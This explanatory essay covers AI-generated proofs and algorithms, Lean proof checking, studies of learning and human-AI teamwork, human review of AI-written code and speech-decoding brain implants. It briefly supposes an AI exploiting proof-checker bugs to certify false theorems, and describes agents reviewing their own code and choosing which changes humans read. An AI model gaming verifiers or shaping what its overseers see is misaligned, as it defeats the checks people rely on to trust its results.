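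The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and most specialists had come to believe that no method could do much better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that reduces this to n^1.9992. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but Claude developed this algorithm instead, producing 16 million tokens without any human input. That is roughly 12 million words, which would take 800 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

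Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two computer scientists in September, and their paper appeared on 5 October. They replaced one of Claude's steps with results that people had already published, strengthened the algorithm and extended it to other problems. Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a simpler argument that saves less time. They had used a swarm of AI agents to look for simplifications. Their version rests on one line of algebra:

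Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

Here j runs from 1 to 3, p₃ is zero, and the three q's add up to zero. Anyone who can multiply out brackets can confirm that everything on the left cancels except the two terms on the right. The identity replaces two multiplications with seven, but the x's and y's can be anything, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that six of the seven products can each be used in k different calculations. If k is 81, a calculation can take as few as 1 + 6/81, or about 1.07, multiplications instead of two. Repeating this on larger and larger blocks of numbers, and skipping unneeded results, produces the faster algorithm.

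Alman and Vassilevska Williams were about as well prepared as any reader could be. The mathematician Arnold Schönhage had published the underlying identity in 1981, and they had tried the same general approach with other identities before Claude found one that worked.

The third result is a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The method, presented by Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the problem, according to her husband, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Khanna, Putterman and Song state that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas. They checked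 the ideas carefully, then simplified and clarified the argument.

Few people will want these algorithms for their speed. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n², and the extra overhead would probably cancel the gain. The previous best spanning-tree method was slower by a factor that grows too slowly to matter much for any real network. Both results are valuable mostly for their ideas, which other researchers can't build on until someone has understood them.

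### How long the rest might take

In early October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, by the count in Aaronson (2026), *Podcast about the Topic*. At that point almost no human had understood any of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which Moshkovitz had worked since about 2009. The conjecture concerns large systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The claim is that even if some solution satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1 percent is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check.

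Moshkovitz found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help. It cited irrelevant work and relied on a strange new code, which she called "some alien craziness". She asked GPT-6 Astra exactly what one component was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. She worked nearly full-time for about three weeks with several leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. She could then give a two-hour talk on her "mental map" of the proof.

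OpenAI's model spent about three hours on a typical problem. If each of the 372 results took one expert three weeks to understand, the total would be 21 years of work. That may be too pessimistic, since few of the other problems are as deep and hundreds of specialists can work at the same time. But more results keep coming. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a result about quantum proofs that would have been among the best of 2025 in its field. A few days after it appeared, Aaronson had to make an effort to remember that it had happened.

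How a company releases a proof affects who explains it. OpenAI published everything, which started what Aaronson calls a "crazy race" to explain messy papers, and the winners may get little credit. Anthropic paid two experts to explain the 3SUM algorithm before announcing it, so the public got a readable paper, but Anthropic chose who wrote it.

### What a proof checker certifies

Aaronson believed the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture before understanding it, partly because experts had read it and partly because Lean had accepted it. Lean works by reducing every claim to rules so simple that a small program, called the kernel, can apply them mechanically. For example, it can define each whole number as the one that comes next after another, and define addition by two rules:

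a + 0 = a

a + next(b) = next(a + b)

To show that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel rewrites 2 + 2 as next(2 + 1), then as next(next(2 + 0)), then as next(next(2)), which is 4. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof reduce to steps of this kind. Because the kernel checks every step, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or how.

A human referee can't check a proof as thoroughly as Lean can. Referees skim routine passages and assume that the cited papers are correct. For 3SUM, the Lean version also proves every earlier result the main theorems depend on. But it doesn't cover the whole paper. For example, Anthropic's list of what it formalised leaves out the versions for real numbers.

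As with the Riemann proof, a person still has to read the statement. To state in Lean that an algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps, someone must define what a computer is and what counts as a step. If those definitions are wrong, the kernel will still certify the proof, but the theorem will be about something else. The certificate also contains no explanation, and would look the same whether the proof used one beautiful idea or a million unrelated cases.

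Lean can also fail. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in the kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and expects that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws to "prove" something false. There was no sign that this had happened. By 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn. Running several independently written checkers, as the Lean community did for the Riemann proof, greatly reduces the risk, because a bug would have to be present in all of them.

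### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Someone looking for two smaller factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order would succeed at the twenty-third, which is 83. Someone who is told that the factors are 83 and 97 needs only one multiplication to confirm it. Two more digits can make this kind of search ten times as long but add only a little to the multiplication. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that online encryption depends on this difference between finding factors and checking them.

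Proofs are also easier to check than to find. If there were ten plausible moves at each step, a fifty-step proof would be one of 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, but a checker would have to examine only its fifty steps. Good mathematicians and AI systems don't search blindly, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still large. PSI's system needed more than two days to find its proof. Claude took months to find the Riemann proof, which one program checked in under half an hour.

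The P versus NP problem, which is whether finding a solution must be harder than checking one, was still open in early December 2026. If P equalled NP, a computer could in principle find any reasonably short proof without much more effort than it takes to check one. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-verified proof that two related classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Most researchers expect that P and NP are different too.

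Easy checks would work just as well for theorems from a superintelligence that nobody trusted. Outside mathematics, checks are often slower and less conclusive. People can test a recipe for a new material by making some, which takes longer than multiplying numbers but gives a clear result. A new drug needs trials that may take years. The results of reforming a country's pensions may take decades to appear, and nobody can rerun those decades without the reform to compare the outcomes.

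In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a system on millions of problems if a program can mark its answers. Open-ended work gives the system less to learn from, and it also leaves users with less to check. Users must judge a proposal by its reasons, which requires much of the knowledge used to produce it, or by the system's record on similar questions.

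### What people keep after using AI

People who use AI to do their work may end up knowing less about that work. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. In several mathematics sessions, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school reviewed a topic with their teacher, practised on problems, and then sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, while others used one of two chatbots based on GPT-4. One chatbot worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had the correct solutions, teachers' advice about common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

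During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those without AI, while the tutor's users did about as well as those without AI. The tutor's safeguards therefore prevented the harm, but its users' gains in practice led to no measurable improvement in the exam. The tutor withheld answers and also had the correct ones to work from, whereas the ordinary chatbot got only about half of the problems right. Because the tutor combined these safeguards, the study can't show which mattered most.

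At Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a similar experiment with adults (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). Fifty-two programmers, most of them junior, completed two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those with AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check a machine's work. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

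Screen recordings showed how people had used the assistant. Those who had it write all their code, or who kept asking it to fix their errors, scored below 40 percent on average. The groups that scored 65 percent or more had asked it to explain ideas, or had it write code and then asked questions until they understood it. The largest of these groups, with seven people, asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. It was faster than every group except the one that had the assistant write all the code. But the groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may have been more curious or able programmers who would have scored well anyway.

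AI tutors can also help people learn more than they would have without them. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students typically learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The instructors had written the lessons and the worked solutions, and the tutor took students through them one step at a time.

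All three experiments taught material that people already understood well, so teachers could supply the right answers and decide what should come first. A new AI proof has no such teachers. Moshkovitz used GPT-6 Astra much as the more successful programmers used their assistant, by asking what a particular part was meant to do, but she had worked on the problem for about seventeen years and knew what to ask.

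## How a human partner affects a faster machine

The experiments on learning measured what people gain from AI systems. Someone who only wants a good answer quickly needs to know how much a human partner helps the system. If the system would work better or much faster alone, people might still accept the loss in quality or speed to understand the work or keep control of it.

### Freestyle chess

Chess players were among the first to find out how a human partner affects a faster machine. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a year later some of the top players began to compete with computer help in León, Spain. From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments, in which a team could be any mixture of people and programs. Players called the mixed teams centaurs. According to *The Rise and Fall*, an account of these events,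 grandmasters with powerful hardware led three of the four teams that reached the last stage of the first tournament, but the fourth team, two amateurs from New Hampshire playing as ZackS, won.

In *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen recalls that the human partner mostly decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Amateurs could win because they rarely had to find good moves themselves. A weak player who knows each program's habits may choose between them better than a grandmaster who trusts his own judgment.

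*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, used a 2013 program, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move. But when Regan ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the teams took slightly fewer than half of the top places. Many of the programs' games allowed more thinking time, which may partly explain that result. Even at the height of freestyle chess, the human's contribution was small enough that one measure showed it and another did not.

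The human partner's contribution shrank further as the chess programs improved. Cowen writes that for years they were so strong that there was no point in choosing between them. The choice later mattered again because of programs that play on very different principles, such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, but another program now makes that choice.

### When a weaker partner lowers the score

Suppose a machine answers a set of questions and a person may overrule it. The pair's accuracy is then

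pair = machine + corrected − spoiled

where "corrected" is the share of questions on which the person replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and "spoiled" is the share on which they do the reverse. If the machine is right 73 percent of the time, the person has 27 points to gain. If it is right 99 percent of the time, they have one point to gain and 99 to lose. Even someone who caught every mistake would make the pair worse than the machine if they also overruled more than one in 99 of its correct answers.

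*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for two tasks, in which a human partner lowered the AI's accuracy on one and raised it on the other. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

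A meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to 2023, found the same pattern. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average pair ahead of about 74 percent of unaided people. But the pairs did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with a g of −0.23. Pairs outscored both partners when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but scored below the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54).

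Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed a loss (−0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain (+0.19), but it may have been due to chance. In over 95 percent of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the machine's advice. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that most of the machines in these experiments were simple classifiers that predate today's language models. It also cites a study of radiologists who did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and treated them as independent evidence when these partly repeated what the radiologists had already seen.

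### Pairs with newer models

In October 2026 the same team published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The results were similar to the earlier ones. Pairs beat people alone (0.53) but did worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

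A person and an AI can do worse together than their combined knowledge would allow. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors on 100 cases based on real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. The 101 American physicians in the trial each wrote plans for six cases, two with help from GPT-5.4 and two without any AI. A panel of doctors had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Physicians did better with AI than without it, but still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They typically had fewer than two exchanges with the model, and they left out many of its good recommendations. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model alone. The physicians therefore knew things that the model had missed, but they lost this advantage by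 leaving out too much of its advice.

The best evidence that a weaker partner can help comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed the answers of 667 people to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people were right 55.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 71 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and the pairs beat GPT-4o alone. People even improved on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself.

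The difference may be that these people could talk to the machine. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which people saw an AI's advice and its explanation but couldn't reply. People who saw the advice did worse than people who didn't on every question the AI got wrong. In the conversations, people who were good at working out what information the AI had got more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and got 29 percent of the questions wrong, which left a lot for a partner to correct. A person also has to understand a machine's answers to question it usefully.

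People can also help by making different mistakes from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of several people and several AI models were the most accurate. If three independent people are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. However, if a machine that is right 99 percent of the time replaces one of them, the majority is right only about 96 percent of the time, which is less accurate than the machine alone.

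The evidence is weaker for the hardest open-ended work. Nobody ran the Riemann project without a mathematician, so there is no way to measure how much Alpöge's guidance added.

### Why the human's share of the time sets a ceiling

Even a partner who improves every answer takes time. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that when a computer can speed up only part of a program, the rest of the program limits the total gain. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates this with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Ready-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, but the total falls only from 60 minutes to 46 because the roasting takes as long as before.

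Call the original working time 1, and let h be the fraction of it that needs a human. The machine takes over the remaining 1 − h and does it s times faster. The new total is

time = h + (1 − h)/s

and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However fast the machine gets, the total time can't fall below h, the human's part, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/h.

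| Human share of the original time | Speed-up with a machine 1,000 times faster | Ceiling with any machine | Ceiling if the human works twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 | 200 |

If a person does 10 percent of a job that used to take 100 hours, their share takes 10 hours. A machine that is 1,000 times faster finishes the other 90 hours' work in under six minutes, so making it faster still would hardly help. The whole job can be done at most 10 times faster than before. If the person worked twice as fast, their share would take 5 hours and the limit would rise to 20 times. Reducing the human share from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the limit to 100 times, and it is usually much easier to give someone a tenth of the reading than to make them read ten times as fast.

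Starting more jobs while the person is busy does not help either. Someone who must spend 10 hours on each job can complete only ten in 100 hours, however many are waiting. If Vinge's mind thinks a million times faster than a person, people could do only about a millionth of the original work and still get half of that speedup, which is roughly a third of a second in a 100-hour job.

The calculation treats h as fixed, but it can change in either direction. A better machine may take over more of the human's part, or it may produce work so unfamiliar that people need longer to judge it.

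### Code that people no longer read

Software development shows this limit in practice. Programmers usually submit a finished change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it goes into the shared program. Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that this used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An AI agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

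Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive AI tools. With the full set of tools, developers recorded 180 percent more commits (small saved changes) but released only 30 percent more finished versions. A blog post of the same title (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to these numbers. If AI makes part of the work 2.8 times faster and the total becomes 1.3 times faster, that part must have been about 36 percent of the original work. The other 64 percent would limit the total speed-up to roughly 1.6 times, however fast AI made its part. The two earlier generations of tools give similar shares. The fit is rough because commits represent varying amounts of work and nobody measured the human hours directly. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if agents write code that needs less review.

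The bottleneck continues after apps are released. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company's total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

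The company kept up largely by having people read less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Since the total had tripled, the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, though their number rose to about 1.7 times what it had been, only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. If the company had kept the share with comments at 39 percent, its volume could have grown only about 1.7 times, not 3.1.

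He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly collapsed, since engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes after merging them. But this coarse measure misses faults nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Human review also misses a lot. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports Anthropic's finding that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs. So when a company reviews less of its code, its understanding of the code may suffer more than the code's quality.

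Other companies report similar pressure. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year and the typical size of each change more than doubled, so each developer produced about three times as much code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 45 percent called review their biggest bottleneck and only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, but the answers fit what He and colleagues measured.

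### Checking a sample

The simplest way to reduce h is to check only part of the work. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a test in which eight language models together took less than an hour to extract data from thousands of studies, a job that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they were extracting, so someone would have to check their work. Redoing 1 percent by hand would take about 65 hours, and the whole job would still be almost 100 times faster than if a person did it all.

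A sample can show how common ordinary mistakes are but reveals little about rare ones. For AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages, although the agents had screened 15,495 records. A second AI system from a different company also checked the data from 30 papers and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. Even if that system made no mistakes, nearly 10 percent of the remaining papers could still contain errors. If one file in 10,000 contains a disastrous fault, someone who reads 300 files at random has only a 3 percent chance of seeing it. Wu and colleagues make the same objection to sampling in medicine, where rare, severe failures matter most.

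People can improve their odds of catching serious mistakes by reading the riskiest work instead of a random part. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, an engineering manager describes leaving style, tests and most bug-fixing to Claude, while experts review legal risk and code that affects security. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that pointing reviewers to the most important concerns was among the most useful strategies. Using AI to review code was not, by itself, associated with less difficulty keeping up. But to focus on the riskiest work, someone has to know where the risks are. Osmani has agents sort the queue of changes, which saves him a lot of time but lets the agents influence which changes he never reads closely.

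### Reading a summary

A summary can in principle cover everything, but in very little detail. If an AI system writes as much in a day as a person could read in sixty years, a summary short enough to read in a day has room for one word for about every 22,000 the system wrote.

The reader can check what the summary includes but can't easily notice what it leaves out. For example, a medical plan that lacks a vital test can look as complete as one that includes it. In the medical cases, over 80 percent of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions.

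Another AI system can compare the summary with the original. Wu and colleagues found that using one model to review another's advice could reduce harm if the final reviewer was strong. Combinations of models from different companies did better than models from one company checking their own work, probably because their errors differed more. But in Kerner's survey, 47 percent of respondents said that their organisations let coding agents review code the agents had written themselves. Even with a good reviewer, people would be trusting a second machine's judgement about what they needed to know.

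### Setting only the goal

People can reduce their share further by stating what they want and accepting whatever meets the description. At 1 bit per character, a 100-word request carries about 500 bits. A 10,000-line program might have 500,000 characters, and if code is as predictable as English, writing it involves about 500,000 bits of choices. The request settles about a thousandth of those. Many of the remaining choices don't matter to the person, but the machine also makes the ones that do matter and that the person didn't think to mention.

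Some wishes are also hard to put into words. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), teams tried to reproduce a target layout from instructions. Teams with a human ended up further from the target than all-AI teams, mostly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. People described the layout bit by bit, while most of the models described all of it at once. No human drew from another human's instructions, so the errors may be partly due to how models interpret phrases such as "a bit wider".

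People may still add the most by choosing goals. HotHardware reports that Anthropic sees a large remaining gap in "research taste", the judgement about which problems are worth solving. Murphy-Hill likewise found reviewers shifting their attention from details to design and intent. People who choose the goals control what the machine pursues but learn little about how it gets there. That is often acceptable when the goal is to prove a theorem, because a proof checker can confirm that the machine met the goal exactly. But a machine told to "make the company more profitable" could do so in ways that the owner would have forbidden.

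### Sharing the load among many people

A larger group of people can keep up with more output and still read it. At an hour a page, fifteen hundred readers could split the written versions of the Riemann proof and finish in about 167 hours each, or a month of full-time work. But each would have read only 167 pages, and would need the others to explain how those pages fit into the rest.

Explaining takes time too. If every reader spent ten minutes telling a director what they had found, the director would be listening for 250 hours, longer than the reading took. Organisations usually solve this with a hierarchy. If each group of ten readers reports to a leader, and each group of ten leaders reports to a manager, the director needs to hear from only 15 managers, which takes two and a half hours. Each manager then has ten minutes to cover nearly 17,000 pages. The organisation could respond to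 a problem on any page if the reader recognised it and everyone above passed it on, but no member would understand the proof.

Organisations often work well in spite of this. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports on a talk by the economist Glen Weyl, who argues that corporations and democracies are already superintelligences because they can do things no individual can. His example is Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement, in which factory workers learned selected facts about the wider production process and used them to improve their own part of it. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers have to "take a bet" on what each one needs to know.

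A car manufacturer can sensibly make that bet because some of its engineers understand how the parts fit together. There might be nobody who understands a superintelligence's output that way, and in that case the machine would have to choose what each person should learn.

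## Brain implants that read out what a person intends

If people could more quickly tell a machine what they want, their joint work would go faster. Typing and speaking depend on muscles, which some engineers hope to bypass by recording a person's intentions directly from the brain. So far they have done this mainly for people who have lost control of their muscles, and nearly all the evidence about how fast such a link can be comes from those patients.

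### From a voltage to a sentence

In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues followed a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Only people used to his speech could understand him. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls his speech muscles. Neurons there still send commands to those muscles when T15, as the researchers call him, tries to talk.

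Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. When a nearby neuron fires, it causes a brief, sharp change in this voltage, called a spike. A computer counts a spike whenever the voltage dips by 4.5 times its typical fluctuation, and it also measures the signal's strength at the frequencies where spikes appear. This produces two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds, or 512 in total.

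A neural network called a decoder turns these numbers into speech sounds. The researchers trained it on sentences that T15 had either copied from a screen or confirmed as correct, so they knew the wording. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder estimates how likely each of the 39 sounds of American English is. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for those that best fit the sounds. If "I need a bath" and "I need a path" fit about equally well, it will probably choose "I need a bath." A larger model compares whole candidate sentences, and the final version typically appears 1.8 seconds after T15 stops.

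T15 then checks the sentence and rates how accurate it was. He can correct it by looking at buttons on the screen or by moving a cursor with the implant. A synthetic voice modelled on his own can read it aloud. The system detects the mouth movements he is trying to make and doesn't need to know what he means.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. The system got 53 percent of his sentences exactly right, he corrected another 13 percent, and he rated 26 percent as mostly correct. Without the implant, he could type about six words a minute with a head-controlled mouse.

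### Words per minute and bits per second

If a word has five characters and each character carries one bit, words per minute divided by 12 gives bits per second. T15's 56 words a minute is 4.7 bits a second, about a third of the rate of ordinary English speech.

Earlier implants were slower or made many more mistakes. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 system that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, and a 2023 system that decoded intended speech at 62 words a minute but got almost a quarter of the words wrong. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that another team reached 78 words a minute that year, but with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. A small vocabulary makes the language model's task easier but greatly limits what the user can say. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are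 paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people who typed with an implant at up to 22 words a minute.

In October 2026 Neuralink reported a faster result from VOICE, its trial of speech implants. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 percent of words wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. Counting only the correct words, the rate was about 5.9 bits a second, compared with 3.9 for the 2023 system.

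| Activity | Speed | Bits per second, before errors |
|---|---|---|
| Intended handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Typing with an implant | up to 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Typing on a phone, no implant | 36 words a minute | 3.0 |
| T15's attempted speech at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Attempted speech (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Neuralink's VOICE participant (2026) | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
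| Ordinary conversation | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Neuralink has not disclosed whether its participant was copying sentences or choosing the words, and copied sentences are easier to decode. When T15 copied sentences from a screen, his best decoder got 99.2 percent of the words right. At that rate, more than 90 percent of his sentences at home, which averaged 11 words, should have been perfect. Only 53 percent were, although he used older decoders for most of that time. In November, US regulators allowed Neuralink to start a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Companies use such trials to seek permission to sell a device.

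Implants that move a cursor have already reached the normal human range. Researchers often test them by having the user select a square that lights up at random on a grid. With 1,000 squares, each correct choice carries about 10 bits, so one correct choice a second gives about 10 bits a second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that the best of three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink users had exceeded that range by January 2026, and that one passed 10 bits a second within a week.

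These scores depend on the grid. On a grid of 196 small squares, T15 scored 2.9 bits a second with his implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker. On a grid of 36 larger squares, he scored 1.7 with the implant and 2.6 with the eye tracker. Someone who only needs to select large buttons may therefore be faster without surgery.

Trying to speak is tiring for someone with ALS, so researchers also want to decode inner speech, the words people think without trying to say them. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded imagined sentences from a large vocabulary, with up to 74 percent of words correct. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that the first long-term user of its implant was speaking freely through it, and that attempted and imagined speech produced distinct patterns in her brain. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink has done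 this for a patient. None of these results shows that people can think words faster than they can say them.

A transcript also leaves out tone of voice. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes work at the University of California, Davis, in which a former singer with ALS used an implant to sing a musical scale. The system produces sound directly, with a delay of 10 milliseconds, and in a reanalysis listeners could make out 94 percent of the words. Because the table counts words and not pitch or timing, it somewhat understates how much information such a voice can convey.

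### What more electrodes would add

Jiang describes the route information takes out of the brain as a funnel with three levels. The widest level is everything the device records, the middle level is the brain states that a decoder can tell apart, and the narrowest is what the person selects, confirms and accepts as their own expression.

T15's system shows how sharply the funnel narrows. His electrodes take 7.7 million voltage readings a second. The decoder chooses among 41 outputs (the 39 sounds, silence and a blank) 12.5 times a second, so it can pass on at most

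12.5 × log₂ 41 ≈ 67 bits/s

The words he produces carry 4.7 bits a second.

Doubling the number of electrodes would double the readings and probably help the decoder too. Speech commands are spread across many noisy neurons, so a decoder may need an enormous amount of raw data to recover a few bits reliably. Paradromics' *Why AI can’t overcome low-resolution BCI data* (2026) argues that neighbouring neurons fire differently enough for bandwidth to grow in proportion to the number of electrodes, provided the electrodes are inside the brain and close to the cells. The company's implant transmitted more than 200 bits a second from the auditory cortex of sheep. Paradromics compares this with roughly 40 bits a second for transcribed speech. But the sheep were hearing sounds, not choosing what to say, so the result measures how much the device can transmit, not how much intended speech it can read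 out.

More electrodes would do much less for T15's own output, because he would still have to think of each sentence and try to say it. Removing every remaining error from his copied sentences would gain him less than one percent. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 with the same 256 electrodes as he switched from voicing words to mouthing them silently, which he found less tiring. In tests, his accuracy fell from over 99 percent to 96.5 percent when he spoke silently, and more electrodes might recover some of that loss.

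Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, provides similar evidence. Musk said that engineers had reached twice the world record for bit rate with only 10 to 15 percent of Arbaugh's electrodes working, though Popular Science could not tell which record Musk meant. If Arbaugh could do that well with so few working electrodes, the number of electrodes probably did not limit the rate.

A sharper recording also gives the user more to sort through, because it could pick up words they considered and rejected, movements they prepared and then cancelled, or feelings they would rather keep private. Jiang compares such an implant to a side-channel probe, a tool for spying on a computer by measuring incidental signals such as its power use. Kunz and colleagues tested an imagined password that switched the decoder on, and the system recognised it more than 98 percent of the time. The password lets users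 control when the implant decodes, but they still have to check the output, because only they can say which words they meant.

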